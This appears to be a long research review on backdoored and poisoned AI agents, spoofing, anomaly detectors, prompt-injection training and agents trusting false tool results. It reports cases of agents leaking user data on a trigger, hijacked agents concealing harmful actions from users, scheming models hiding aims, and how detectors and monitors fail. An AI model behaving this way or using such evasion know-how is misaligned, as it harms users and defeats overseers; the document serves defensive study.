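Boisvert and colleagues used two benchmarks, τ-Bench, in which an agent uses software tools to handle customer requests for a shop or an airline, and WebArena, in which it carries out tasks on websites. The student models were mostly small open ones, namely Qwen2.5 with 3 or 7 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The attacker usually wanted the agent to send the user's confidential details, or a description of the user's task, to an outside server whenever a trigger appeared. The researchers say that poisoning as little as 2% of the data can cause leaks with over 80% success, and many of their individual results are higher.

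| Attack | Leaks when the trigger appeared, τ-Bench | Leaks when the trigger appeared, WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned traces supplied directly | 97.1% (100 traces, 2.5% of the data) | 99.1% (454 examples, 1%) |
| Backdoored model, after clean fine-tuning | Over 90% | 100% |
| Poisoned environment | 100% (200 traces, 5%) | 91.7% (1,242 examples, 2.3%) |

On τ-Bench, the leak rate rose sharply between 80 and 100 poisoned traces. The agent never leaked data with 40 poisoned traces, leaked it 1% of the time with 80, and leaked it 97% of the time with 100. Larger models were no safer. With 5% of the data poisoned, the versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all leaked data in more than 99% of triggered cases, compared with 47% for the smallest version.

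The agents did not leak data when the trigger was absent, and they got better at ordinary tasks. Qwen2.5-7B completed 23% of τ-Bench tasks before training, 42% after clean training and 35% after training with 5% poisoned traces. A developer with no cleanly trained model for comparison would see only the improvement from 23% to 35%.

In the environment attack, the trigger was the planted instruction itself, so the leaks could have come from ordinary prompt injection rather than from training. To check, Boisvert and colleagues showed the same text to the students before training. The students leaked data 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena, well below the rates after training. A student trained on clean traces would have made a fairer comparison. Before training, Llama 3.1 completed only 0.6% of WebArena tasks, so it may sometimes have failed to carry out the attacker's instruction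 because it was bad at using websites.

An investigator can use these rates to estimate how many runs are needed to compare a suspect agent with a known-good copy. If the copy obeys the planted text 17% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance that it obeys in all five of five runs is 0.17⁵, or about 1 in 7,000. If the suspect agent obeys in all five, that would therefore be strong evidence of altered weights. At a rate of 41%, the copy's chance is about 1 in 86, so the investigator should run more tests.

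### Attempts to remove or detect the backdoor

Fine-tuning the backdoored models on thousands of clean examples did not remove the backdoor, even on WebArena, where the clean examples came from the same dataset the researchers had poisoned. But these backdoors were unusually strong, because the researchers had poisoned half the training data on τ-Bench and a quarter on WebArena. A weaker backdoor might fade faster. Weak backdoors also did not always carry over to new tasks. When the researchers poisoned 5% of the shop traces, the smallest Qwen model leaked data in 47% of triggered shop tasks but only 1% of airline tasks, while the 7-billion-parameter model leaked data in 82% of airline tasks.

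Reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for completing tasks didn't stop the leaks. Three rounds of it on 200 shop tasks raised the completion rate from 35% to 45%, but the agent still leaked data 99.6% of the time when the trigger appeared. The trigger was absent from those tasks, so the training never penalized a leak. Even with the trigger present, an agent that leaked the data and then finished the task would have earned the full reward.

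Four safety models also screened the traces before training. None caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned ones. Environment poisoning should be easier to spot because it leaves the attacker's instruction in the trace. A model called AprielGuard caught 69% of these traces on WebArena with no false alarms, but only 10% on τ-Bench. Even on WebArena, removing the traces it caught would leave about 380 poisoned examples. Direct poisoning started to have an effect at 225 examples and almost always worked at 454, so environment poisoning might still succeed with 380.

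Two safety models monitoring the agents made little difference. The better one cut the success rate of environment poisoning on WebArena from 92% to 85%, and neither changed the rate on τ-Bench.

A method called Watch the Weights compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, then flags tasks whose internal activity lines up unusually strongly with the main changes. Boisvert and colleagues tested it on the backdoored models. It flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of harmless tasks on τ-Bench and 100% on WebArena, so its alarms were useless. They attribute the false alarms to the data they used to define normal activity, which differed too much from the real tasks.

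### Altered code that spoofs the operators

An attacker can also compromise a system first and then use it to spoof the people watching it. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, altered the controllers that ran uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The controllers were not AI agents, but they too acted on sensor readings.

One version of the attack closed valves so that the gas pressure inside the centrifuges rose. According to Ralph Langner, a German engineer who analyzed the worm, it first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and then played them back in a loop during the attack. The operators' screens showed the plant running normally. The controller's original program also kept running, but it received the same recorded readings, so nothing triggered it to intervene.

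Stuxnet also altered the software that engineers used to inspect the controllers, so it showed them the original code. An engineer who compared that code with a known-good copy would have found a match. To check properly, the engineer would have needed a clean computer to read the code and a pressure gauge whose signal did not pass through the controller.

The drone with altered software could deceive its owner in the same way, by reporting a normal flight to the customer's house while it flew to the field. If the owner uses a second AI agent to monitor deliveries, that agent is being spoofed, because it is intact but its observations are false. Retraining the monitor to be more careful would not repair the drone's software.

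### Is a misleading context the same as altered weights?

All of this treats context and weights as different. A skeptic might say they differ only in where the numbers are stored, since reading a page can change a model's behavior much as training does.

*Learning without training* (2025) gives this objection a mathematical form. Inside a language model, a step called attention combines the current input with the context into a list of numbers, and a table of weights W then multiplies that list. Let the list be a without the context and a + d with it. Then

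W(a + d) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

The second equation holds because aᵀa = ‖a‖². So at this step, adding the context has the same effect as leaving it out and changing the weights by ΔW. For example, if the weight is a single number, 2, and the context raises the signal from 3 to 4, the output is 8. Without the context, a weight of 8/3 would give the same output.

In a simplified linear model, the match with training is closer still. Examples in the context change the output exactly as one step of gradient descent on those examples would. Suppose the model predicts y = ωx, starting from ω = 0, and the context contains two examples in which x = 1 gives y = 2 and x = 2 gives y = 4. With the error measured as ½(ωx − y)² and a learning rate of 0.1, one step gives

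ω = 0 + 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1

The model then predicts 3 for x = 3, whether it read the examples or trained on them. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the original result. The algebra is sound, so while a false document is in the context, it can do as much harm as some changes to the weights.

However, the stored weights never change. The model computes with W throughout, and ΔW is only another way of describing the effect of d. If someone removes the document, d and ΔW both become zero, and the model is exactly as it was before. ΔW also depends on a, which varies with the input, so in general no single set of altered weights is equivalent to the document. Real training changes the stored weights, and those changes remain after the context is cleared.

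An investigator can use this difference to find out why the invoice agent has started paying a thief. They can open a new session with memory switched off, then restore the original settings, then load the original weights, and note which step corrects the payments. Even if the first step corrects them, the agent may still have a backdoor triggered by one of the emails, so the investigator also has to give the same emails to a known-good copy and check whether it pays the thief as often.

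## Do anomaly checks built for one kind of attack catch the other?

Restoring an invoice agent's memory, settings and weights one at a time can show why it is paying a thief, but only after the payments have started. An anomaly check could detect the problem sooner by comparing current activity with a trusted reference, such as a few hundred ordinary invoices, and flagging whatever doesn't fit. Because it needs no description of the attack, one check might catch both spoofing and compromise.

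### What a check can examine

The simplest check examines only the input. For text, a common method is to measure perplexity, which is how improbable the words are according to a language model. Lin, Lao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *UniGuardian* on prompts containing backdoor triggers. When the trigger was the fragment "cf", the AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.71. Another trigger, "I watched 3D movies", is a normal English sentence that is dangerous only because of the model's altered weights. With that trigger, the AUROC fell to between 0.29 and 0.41, so the check tended to rate prompts with the trigger as more normal than prompts without it.

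A check can also examine the model itself, for example by comparing its weights with an earlier version or by searching for a trigger. Such a check can't detect spoofing, because spoofing changes what the model observes and leaves its weights unchanged.

Checking the model's activations is more promising. These are the numbers the model computes on the way from an observation to an output. They depend on both the observation o and the weights θ, so an attack on either can change them.

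Researchers call the search for such traces mechanistic anomaly detection. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates it with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. The model might output a picture of a safe diamond because it predicts that the diamond will stay there or that someone will tamper with the cameras. The picture is the same either way, so a check has to examine how the model arrived at it. The check doesn't have to explain all of the model's reasoning, which *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) presents as the method's advantage over approaches that try to.

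### Why both attacks can look abnormal inside a network

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared adversarial examples with images containing a backdoor trigger in *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?* Both looked much like the original image in the first few layers of a network, then like the attacker's chosen class in deeper layers. Ordinary images rarely switch class between layers, so a switch is a sign of either attack.

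The two attacks differ in how far they push an image past the decision boundary, the line where the model's answer changes. Suppose a classifier gives each image a score and labels it a stop sign if the score is negative and a speed limit sign if it is positive. Three stop signs score −1, −3 and −6. An attacker making adversarial examples changes each image separately and as little as possible, so all three might end up at 0.1. A backdoor trigger is usually the same for every image, so it has to be strong enough for the image furthest from the boundary. If it adds 7 to every score, the three images end up at 6, 4 and 1.

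If the boundary moves from 0 to 0.5, the three adversarial examples are classified as stop signs again, but the triggered images are still classified as speed limit signs. A real backdoor attack also changes the model, which can move the triggered images even farther from the boundary. There are exceptions, since some adversarial attacks use one pattern for all images and some backdoors use a different trigger for each.

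### Four detectors tried on both attacks

Jin and colleagues then tested whether four detectors designed for adversarial examples also catch backdoors. They describe this as the first systematic study of the question. They used classifiers for handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces, with two triggers for the faces. The scores below are averages over these four cases.

| Detector | What it measures | Change needed for backdoors | AUROC, adversarial examples | AUROC, backdoors |
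|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model mutation | How often noise in the weights changes the answer | More noise, and a reversed test | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Activation space | How often the apparent class switches between layers | None | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Kernel density | Distance from normal images with the same answer, in the last hidden layer | None | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | How distances to the nearest normal images are spread, over several layers | None | 0.88 | 0.90 |

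Model mutation needed a reversed test for triggered images because of the decision boundary. Adding a little noise to the model's weights moves the boundary slightly, which changes the model's answers for many adversarial examples. To find triggered images, the detector instead adds enough noise to change the answers for most normal images, then flags the images whose answers stay the same.

The other three detectors worked on backdoors without redesign, and two of them could keep the same alarm threshold. That comes close to transfer in the strict sense, although AUROC doesn't show whether the false alarm rate stayed the same. Across all detectors and cases, backdoors were easier to detect than adversarial examples in 10 of 16 comparisons and harder in five. Three of those five involved a watermark spread across the whole face, and kernel density scored only 0.71 on it.

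Detectors that relied on adversarial examples being fragile did not catch backdoors. One method adds noise to an image many times and takes the most common answer, and another smooths the image and checks whether the model's confidence changes. Both catch adversarial examples because a small disturbance undoes the attack. A backdoor trigger such as a white square in the corner of an image survives noise and smoothing, so the model keeps giving the attacker's answer. The bank's noise defense in Goldwasser and colleagues' example has the same limit.

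These networks were small by current standards; the largest had 122 million weights. Jin and colleagues also left for later work the case of an attacker who designs the backdoor to avoid the detectors.

### The same idea in language models

A standard activation-distance detector records a model's activations on trusted inputs and measures how far a new input's activations are from their average. Plain distance would be misleading, because some activations vary a lot and many vary together. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance D, which corrects for this:

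D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the list of activations on the new input, μ is their average on trusted inputs, and Σ records how much each one varies and how strongly they vary together. Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If both equal 1, D is about 1.0, because they usually rise together. If one is 1 and the other is −1, D is about 4.5, even though neither value is unusual by itself.

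*mad research update*, from the open research group EleutherAI, reports tests of this detector on both an altered language model and adversarial images. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights to answer accurately when a prompt used certain names and to follow an unreliable rule when it used others. They gave the detector only easy questions with the first set of names, then tested it on harder questions with names that weren't in those easy questions. Its average AUROC was 0.87, with near-perfect scores on most subjects and poor ones on a few.

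On adversarial images, the same kind of detector scored about 0.8 with a standard classifier but no better than chance with one built to resist adversarial examples.

Success on one language model also did little to predict success on another. For *mad research update 2*, EleutherAI trained Llama 3.1 8B in the same way, and every detector did poorly outside arithmetic. The model still followed the unreliable rule for the second set of names, but its activations in the two cases were closer together. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop abnormal behavior that matters in practice and that these methods would not reliably detect, and put the work aside.

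Lin and colleagues designed a check for both kinds of attack. It hides a few words of the prompt at a time and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. If hiding one group of words changes them far more than hiding any other, those words may be controlling the output.

| Attack | AUROC of the word-hiding check |
|---|---|
| Backdoors | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Prompt injection | 0.75 to 0.90 |
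| Misleading tags added to text | 0.75 to 0.81 |

Hiding a word removes it completely, which may be why hiding words worked on backdoors when smoothing an image did not. The check did noticeably worse on the two kinds of spoofing. The tests used different models, so the comparison isn't exact, and Lin and colleagues counted only attacks that succeeded. They say the check is weaker against an attacker who rewrites the whole prompt, because there is then no small group of words to find.

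### Changing the weights to see which inputs belong together

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. Their method tests whether a new input depends on the same parts of the model as trusted inputs do. It works as follows:

1. Record the model's output on the new input and on each trusted input. Nobody has to know whether these outputs are correct.
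2. Change the weights slightly, using random noise, small training steps on ordinary data and a pull back toward the original values. Repeat this to get many slightly different versions of the model, 1,000 in the language tests.
3. For each version, measure the loss on every input, which here means how improbable that version finds the output recorded in step 1.
4. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted input, and take the average. A low average is suspicious.

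For example, four versions of an image classifier might have losses of 1, 3, 2 and 4 on a trusted photo of an airplane. If their losses on a new photo are 2, 4, 3 and 5, the two lists rise and fall together and the correlation is 1. If their losses on a triggered image are 6, 1, 1 and 6, the correlation is 0. The model calls all three images airplanes, but its answer on the triggered image depends on something different from its answers on the other two.

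For small changes to the weights, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is approximately

g₁ᵀ S g₂

where g₁ and g₂ list how sensitive each loss is to each weight, and S describes how much the method varies the weights. If the first loss depends only on one weight and the second only on another, and the method varies the two weights independently, the result is zero. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor has to work roughly like this. An attacker who changes weights that matter to ordinary inputs will damage ordinary performance, and somebody will notice. The backdoor therefore has to use combinations of weights that ordinary inputs hardly depend on.

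They tested this on a network with about 12,500 weights. For clean images, 208 combinations of weights accounted for 90% of the sensitivity, compared with 1,605 for triggered images. The method should work when a particular measure is above 1, and here it was 1.15, which is a narrow margin. They warn that larger models may behave differently.

The results on language models were much better than that margin suggests. One backdoor responded to a fixed tag in the prompt. Another, with a contextual trigger, made the model insult users whose short biography implied they were software engineers.

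| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best other activation method | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed tag | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, contextual trigger | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

All the methods did well on the fixed tag once the model had learned the backdoor thoroughly, but the standard activation-distance detector was barely better than chance on the contextual trigger. Activation-based detectors also work less well when someone has trained a model to hide the difference in its activations. Functional attribution still worked on one such model, but that model had not learned to evade functional attribution.

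Keenan and colleagues rated defenses against image backdoors with a score that rises as attack success drops and falls as ordinary accuracy drops. A defense that changes nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. Their best method for checking images one at a time averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defense. When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned instead of 5%, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59. Some of that drop may reflect weaker backdoors, which leave less for a defense to prevent.

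The evidence that this method also detects spoofing is weaker. Keenan and colleagues tried it on adversarial images with the settings from their backdoor tests, and it scored between 0.880 and 0.982 on four kinds of attack. But they used one small image classifier and a version of the method that scores a whole batch of inputs together. Adversarial images made in the same way may resemble each other, which would make them easier to find in a batch than one at a time. An agent that has to decide about each invoice as it arrives couldn't use the batch version. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it doesn't cover prompt injection or any other attack on text.

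A variant of the method also detected images that were merely unlike the training data, with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.90. This helps find unfamiliar inputs, but it suggests that such a check could also flag a legitimate invoice in an unusual format.

Keenan and colleagues also suggest that backdoors are more fragile than ordinary behavior when the weights change, whereas Jin and colleagues found that triggered images were the most robust. Both could be right, because they ran different tests. Jin's team added heavy noise to a network's final layers and counted changed answers, while Keenan's team made small changes and measured losses, which can rise a long way before an answer changes. Correlation avoids part of this disagreement because it measures whether losses rise together, regardless of which rise more.

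### Backdoors that use ordinary parts of the model

All of these methods need the attack to produce unusual processing. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied a backdoor that seems to rely mostly on the model's normal abilities. A sequence of three Latin words triggers a switch from English to French or German. The developers added this trigger to models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights during the first stage of training.

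The researchers studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information between words. They gave the model a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely a French or German continuation became. They then found the heads that matter when a model continues text already in French or German without a trigger. Three to six of the ten most important heads were the same in both cases, far more than chance would produce.

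Lasnier and colleagues conclude that checks for unusual activations may miss some backdoors. Such checks might still find something earlier in the model, since it detected the trigger within the first quarter of its layers. The researchers studied only harmless backdoors that switch the model's language, and leave open whether harmful ones work the same way.

This matters for functional attribution too. In Keenan and colleagues' language tests, the triggered response was an insult that the model would almost never produce otherwise, so it's not surprising that it depended on different weights. A backdoored invoice agent would make a payment, as it does every day. If the backdoor used the agent's ordinary payment routine and changed only the account number, the losses on triggered invoices might move much more closely with those on trusted invoices. None of these studies tested that case.

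Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Comparing clean and backdoored models on the same prompts, they found five features that changed noticeably in at least two of three different backdoors. Suppressing one of these features made a backdoor they hadn't used in the search 96% less successful.

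The detection results don't fully support the claim of a shared structure. A classifier trained on one backdoor and applied to others had an average AUROC between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model. How the attacker installed the backdoor also mattered. The feature that cut one backdoor's success by 96% cut success by only 42% when the researchers produced similar behavior by editing the weights directly. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the shared structure is not universal.

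The two findings can both be true. Several backdoors could share features because they all use some ordinary ability, such as switching between response styles. Those features might also become active when a user openly asks for a change of style, and a detector based on them would then raise false alarms. Every attack in the Mahmoud study was a backdoor, so even a perfect result would have shown that detection transfers from one compromise to another, but not to spoofing.

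### How many alarms are real?

Suppose an agent takes in a million inputs, of which 100 are hostile. Its detector catches 95% of the hostile ones and has a false positive rate of 1%. The number of alarms is then

0.95 × 100 + 0.01 × 999,900 = 95 + 9,999 = 10,094

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred comes from an attack. If someone spends five minutes on each alarm, finding the 95 attacks takes about 840 hours, and another five attacks go undetected.

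Most of the detectors above aren't even this good. If the scores of harmless and hostile inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.982 catches about 74% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. At 0.87, the average for EleutherAI's detector, it catches about 23%, and at 0.75, near the bottom of the range for prompt injection, about 9%.

The detector in the example could flag no more than about one harmless input in 10,500 if half its alarms were to be real. Published tests are often too small to show whether a detector meets that limit. The language tests of functional attribution used 313 clean inputs, and a detector that raised no false alarms on that many could still have an actual false positive rate of nearly 1%.

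A second check can help a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it is equally accurate and its errors are independent, requiring both checks to raise an alarm leaves about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones. But two checks that both react to unfamiliar inputs will tend to flag the same unusual but legitimate invoices, so the improvement would be smaller.

Computing time also limits how checks can be combined. Functional attribution took about 26 seconds per input on Llama 3.1 8B with a high-end graphics processor, so a million inputs would take one processor about 300 days. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation check first and using functional attribution on the inputs it flags. The slow check would then never examine an attack that the fast one misses. On the contextual trigger, where the standard activation detector scored 0.554, it would flag triggered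 inputs hardly more often than clean ones.

### Attacks that look normal

An email that gives a thief's account number as a supplier's new one could pass every check described here, much as forged satellite signals that agree with each other pass a residual check. The agent reads the email as it would a genuine notice, so its activations are ordinary. Hiding the account number changes the output, but so would hiding a genuine one. Slightly changing the agent's weights should affect the losses on the false email and on trusted emails in similar ways, because the agent uses the same abilities for both.

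The lack of wider effects might expose such a false reading. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) separates false readings from real changes in a system by whether the effects spread. For example, if a thermometer wrongly shows that a furnace is overheating, the rooms around the furnace don't get warmer. This test is harder to apply to an agent, because the agent acts on the false reading and so produces real effects, as the drone did when it received a false position and flew south.

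Checks can also fail when the trusted examples they compare against contain the attack. Keenan and colleagues added triggered images to their trusted set. When these made up 5% of the set, the AUROC of one version of their method fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Images with a different trigger made almost no difference, so the main danger is contamination by the same backdoor the check is meant to find. An owner who collects trusted examples from an agent's past work could unknowingly include triggered ones.

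A model that is secretly loyal to an attacker may be even harder to catch. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, a forum post on open problems in the field, points out that researchers train backdoored test models to misbehave. A scheming model, one that hides its aims until it can act on them, might instead misbehave in a way it never had before. Success at catching planted backdoors may therefore be weak evidence that a check would catch such a model.

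If an alteration is always active, every example of the agent's behavior contains it. Suppose the owner of the drone with altered software builds a reference from that drone's flights. Each of those flights ended 500 meters south of the customer's house, so the check would treat another delivery there as normal and might raise an alarm if the drone delivered to the right address.

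## How well does training an agent to doubt its inputs work?

A false email about a supplier's bank account can pass an anomaly check because the agent reads it as it would a genuine one. Developers can also try training the agent to question what it observes. The invoice agent might then ignore an instruction planted in an email, or check a new account number before paying. Nobody has tampered with the weights of the agents discussed here, so when one fails, its training has failed.

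### How developers train doubt

Developers use three main kinds of training:

- They rank instructions by source, and train the model to follow its developer and user but not a web page.
- They show the model examples of injected text, and train it to carry on with the user's task.
- They reward the model for checking or resisting false tool results, and for using true ones.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe two ways to train on injected text. In imitation training, the developer records what the agent does with clean inputs, adds an attack to those inputs, and trains the agent to take the same actions anyway. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts for itself with the attack present and receives a reward

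r = u × (1 − v)

where u is 1 if it finishes the user's task and v is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. An agent that finishes the user's task and ignores the attack earns 1. One that obeys the attacker earns 0, and so does one that gives up.

This reward doesn't measure whether the agent believes false claims. During training, the information around the planted instruction is genuine, so the agent learns to ignore the instruction and rely on everything else.

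### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, and it ranks instructions in a "chain of command". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction has an authority level, depending on whether it comes from OpenAI, a developer or a user, and that this level determines which one takes precedence when instructions conflict. Tool results have no authority of their own. Under the first version of the Model Spec, as quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, models were to assume that tool outputs and attached files contain untrusted data, and to treat any instructions in them as information.

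OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganization around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it also updates the chain of command and adds guidance on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the treatment of tool results has probably not changed much. The guidance on memories could matter for security, because a poisoned memory looks like evidence of what the user wants.

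Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers how Claude should treat both instructions and claims. Claude should give weight to instructions from three parties: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on its Claude models, and users. Tool results, documents, search results and the output of another copy of Claude working as an assistant are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. How much Claude believes an input should depend on its source. It can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be skeptical of low-quality websites.

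The constitution also tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified messages that claim to come from Anthropic. When a user's message includes text supposedly from the business running the product, Claude should be warier of requests to loosen restrictions than of requests to be more cautious. This limits what an impostor can unlock, but an impostor who only wants the agent to do less faces less suspicion.

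These documents describe the developers' aims. In experiments, models fall short of those aims much less often when they face planted instructions than when they face false claims.

### How often planted instructions still work

In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, and every model failed at least once. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%.

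In most of the scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and didn't mention it in its reply to the user. In one scenario, an assistant had to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. This requirement makes the success rates lower than the rates of harmful action alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those.

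The competition also made attacks easier, because attackers could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. An attacker who can respond to what the agent does might succeed more often.

A 0.5% success rate is still a problem if the attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of succeeding, about 140 attempts would give the attacker an even chance of at least one success. In practice, some tasks were much harder to attack than others, and Opus 4.5 was never hijacked in 24 of its 37 scenarios. But for every model, successes kept accumulating at a fairly steady rate.

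Training seems to matter more than general ability. Scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with resistance to attack, and the correlation was not statistically significant. The Claude and GPT models did clearly better than the rest. But training against injection doesn't guarantee a good result. Meta's SecAlign 70B had that kind of training, and it was among the open-weight models, which were generally less robust.

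The most successful technique was planting text that imitated the agent's own reasoning. This fits the finding in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify the source of text more by its style than by its tags. Most of the models had step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the technique may work differently on models that reason.

Dziemian and colleagues also tested whether attacks that succeeded against one model worked on others. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. Testing a well-trained model with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore make it look more secure than it is.

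Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The 2025 rates are for models that their developers have since replaced.

### Can more attacks make worse training?

Developers often use automated tools to find attacks, then train the agent on the ones that succeed. He and colleagues found that a tool that finds more attacks may not produce a safer agent. They ran two tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

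The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on each collection, then tested them with three new kinds of attack on 40 different tasks. The table gives the result for whichever attack worked best.

| Model and training | Hijacked, RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked, PISmith's attacks | Ordinary tasks done, RL-Hammer's attacks | Ordinary tasks done, PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
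| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 54.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 29.9% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 15.5% | 16.5% |

Training on PISmith's collection produced the worse agent in three of four cases, but three of the four gaps are only one or two tasks. On Llama, the two collections were also almost the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks. The evidence that a bigger collection does harm therefore comes mostly from the first row, and a gap of 19 to 11 would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. "Easier to hijack" means easier than the agent trained on the other collection. Both collections probably helped, because the 40 tasks were ones on which simple attacks had already hijacked the untrained Qwen3-4B (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red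 team may be finding the same prompt injection*).

He et al. blame repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it earns the most reward by using that trick everywhere. Both tools also earn rewards for variety, but only variety in wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that the tool could satisfy its variety measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist only that trick.

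To test this, the researchers had a language model describe how each attack works, reduced the descriptions to a short list of techniques, and scored how well the list explained attacks from a different source, with 1 meaning fully. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.20 early in the run, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first stages. This explains why extra attacks might add nothing, but it explains less well why they would do harm, since both tools stopped improving.

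The researchers then built a tool that earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique missing from its list. Its score reached about 0.60. They also trained the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, and gave it feedback on individual words of its output instead of one score for the whole task. Zorz reports that standard attacks then worked less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times hijacked up to 10% of the 40 tasks.

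### When agents believe a tool over their own correct answer

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested how 14 models handle plain falsehoods from three tools: a web search, a second language model that summarizes documents, and a program that runs code. They ran each tool normally, then changed the part of its result that answered the question. A search for Germany's chancellor, for example, would name Olaf Scholz, who had left office.

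The adoption rate is how often the false content ended up in the agent's final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three tries.

| Tool | What the researchers changed | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | The answer, to a plausible wrong one | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
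| Summarizing model | One main claim, to a false one | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code runner | Numbers, by a factor of up to 2, often with the sign reversed | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

A high adoption rate is not always a fault, because agents search for information they lack. A high override rate is harder to excuse, because the agent already had the right answer. All 14 models could correctly name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after a false search result. When the search results gave an answer unrelated to the question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, agents repeated it 12.6% of the time.

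Larger models generally did better, though not with every tool. On a smaller set of search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted the false answer about half the time, with override rates of 33% to 40%. Errors also combined in tasks where an agent had to look up a fact and then calculate with it. Accuracy fell from over 98% with correct results to 20% to 26% when both tools were wrong.

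Agents often noticed the problem. They called the code runner more often when its results were false, which suggests that they were rechecking. Two Qwen models show their full reasoning. When they gave the code runner's false answer, they mentioned a conflict in their reasoning 88% to 96% of the time and stated the correct number there 64% to 73% of the time. Across the search and code tests, agents warned the user in only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a falsehood, so a company that reads only those answers would miss most of this doubt.

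On arithmetic, six models adopted 40.2% of false numbers from the code runner but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same numbers. The source may not explain the whole gap, because the setups differed in other ways, such as whether the agent had a tool at all. Still, these models seem to have trusted a tool more than a user for facts, even though developers rank tools below users as a source of instructions.

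### What reduced the overreliance

Yang and colleagues tried changing the prompt, labeling the tool results, training the models further and adjusting their internal activity. They prompted six models to compare tool results with what they already knew, to verify conflicting results with more tool calls, or to disclose conflicts to the user. Each cell below gives the rate at which the model adopted false results, followed by its accuracy with correct ones.

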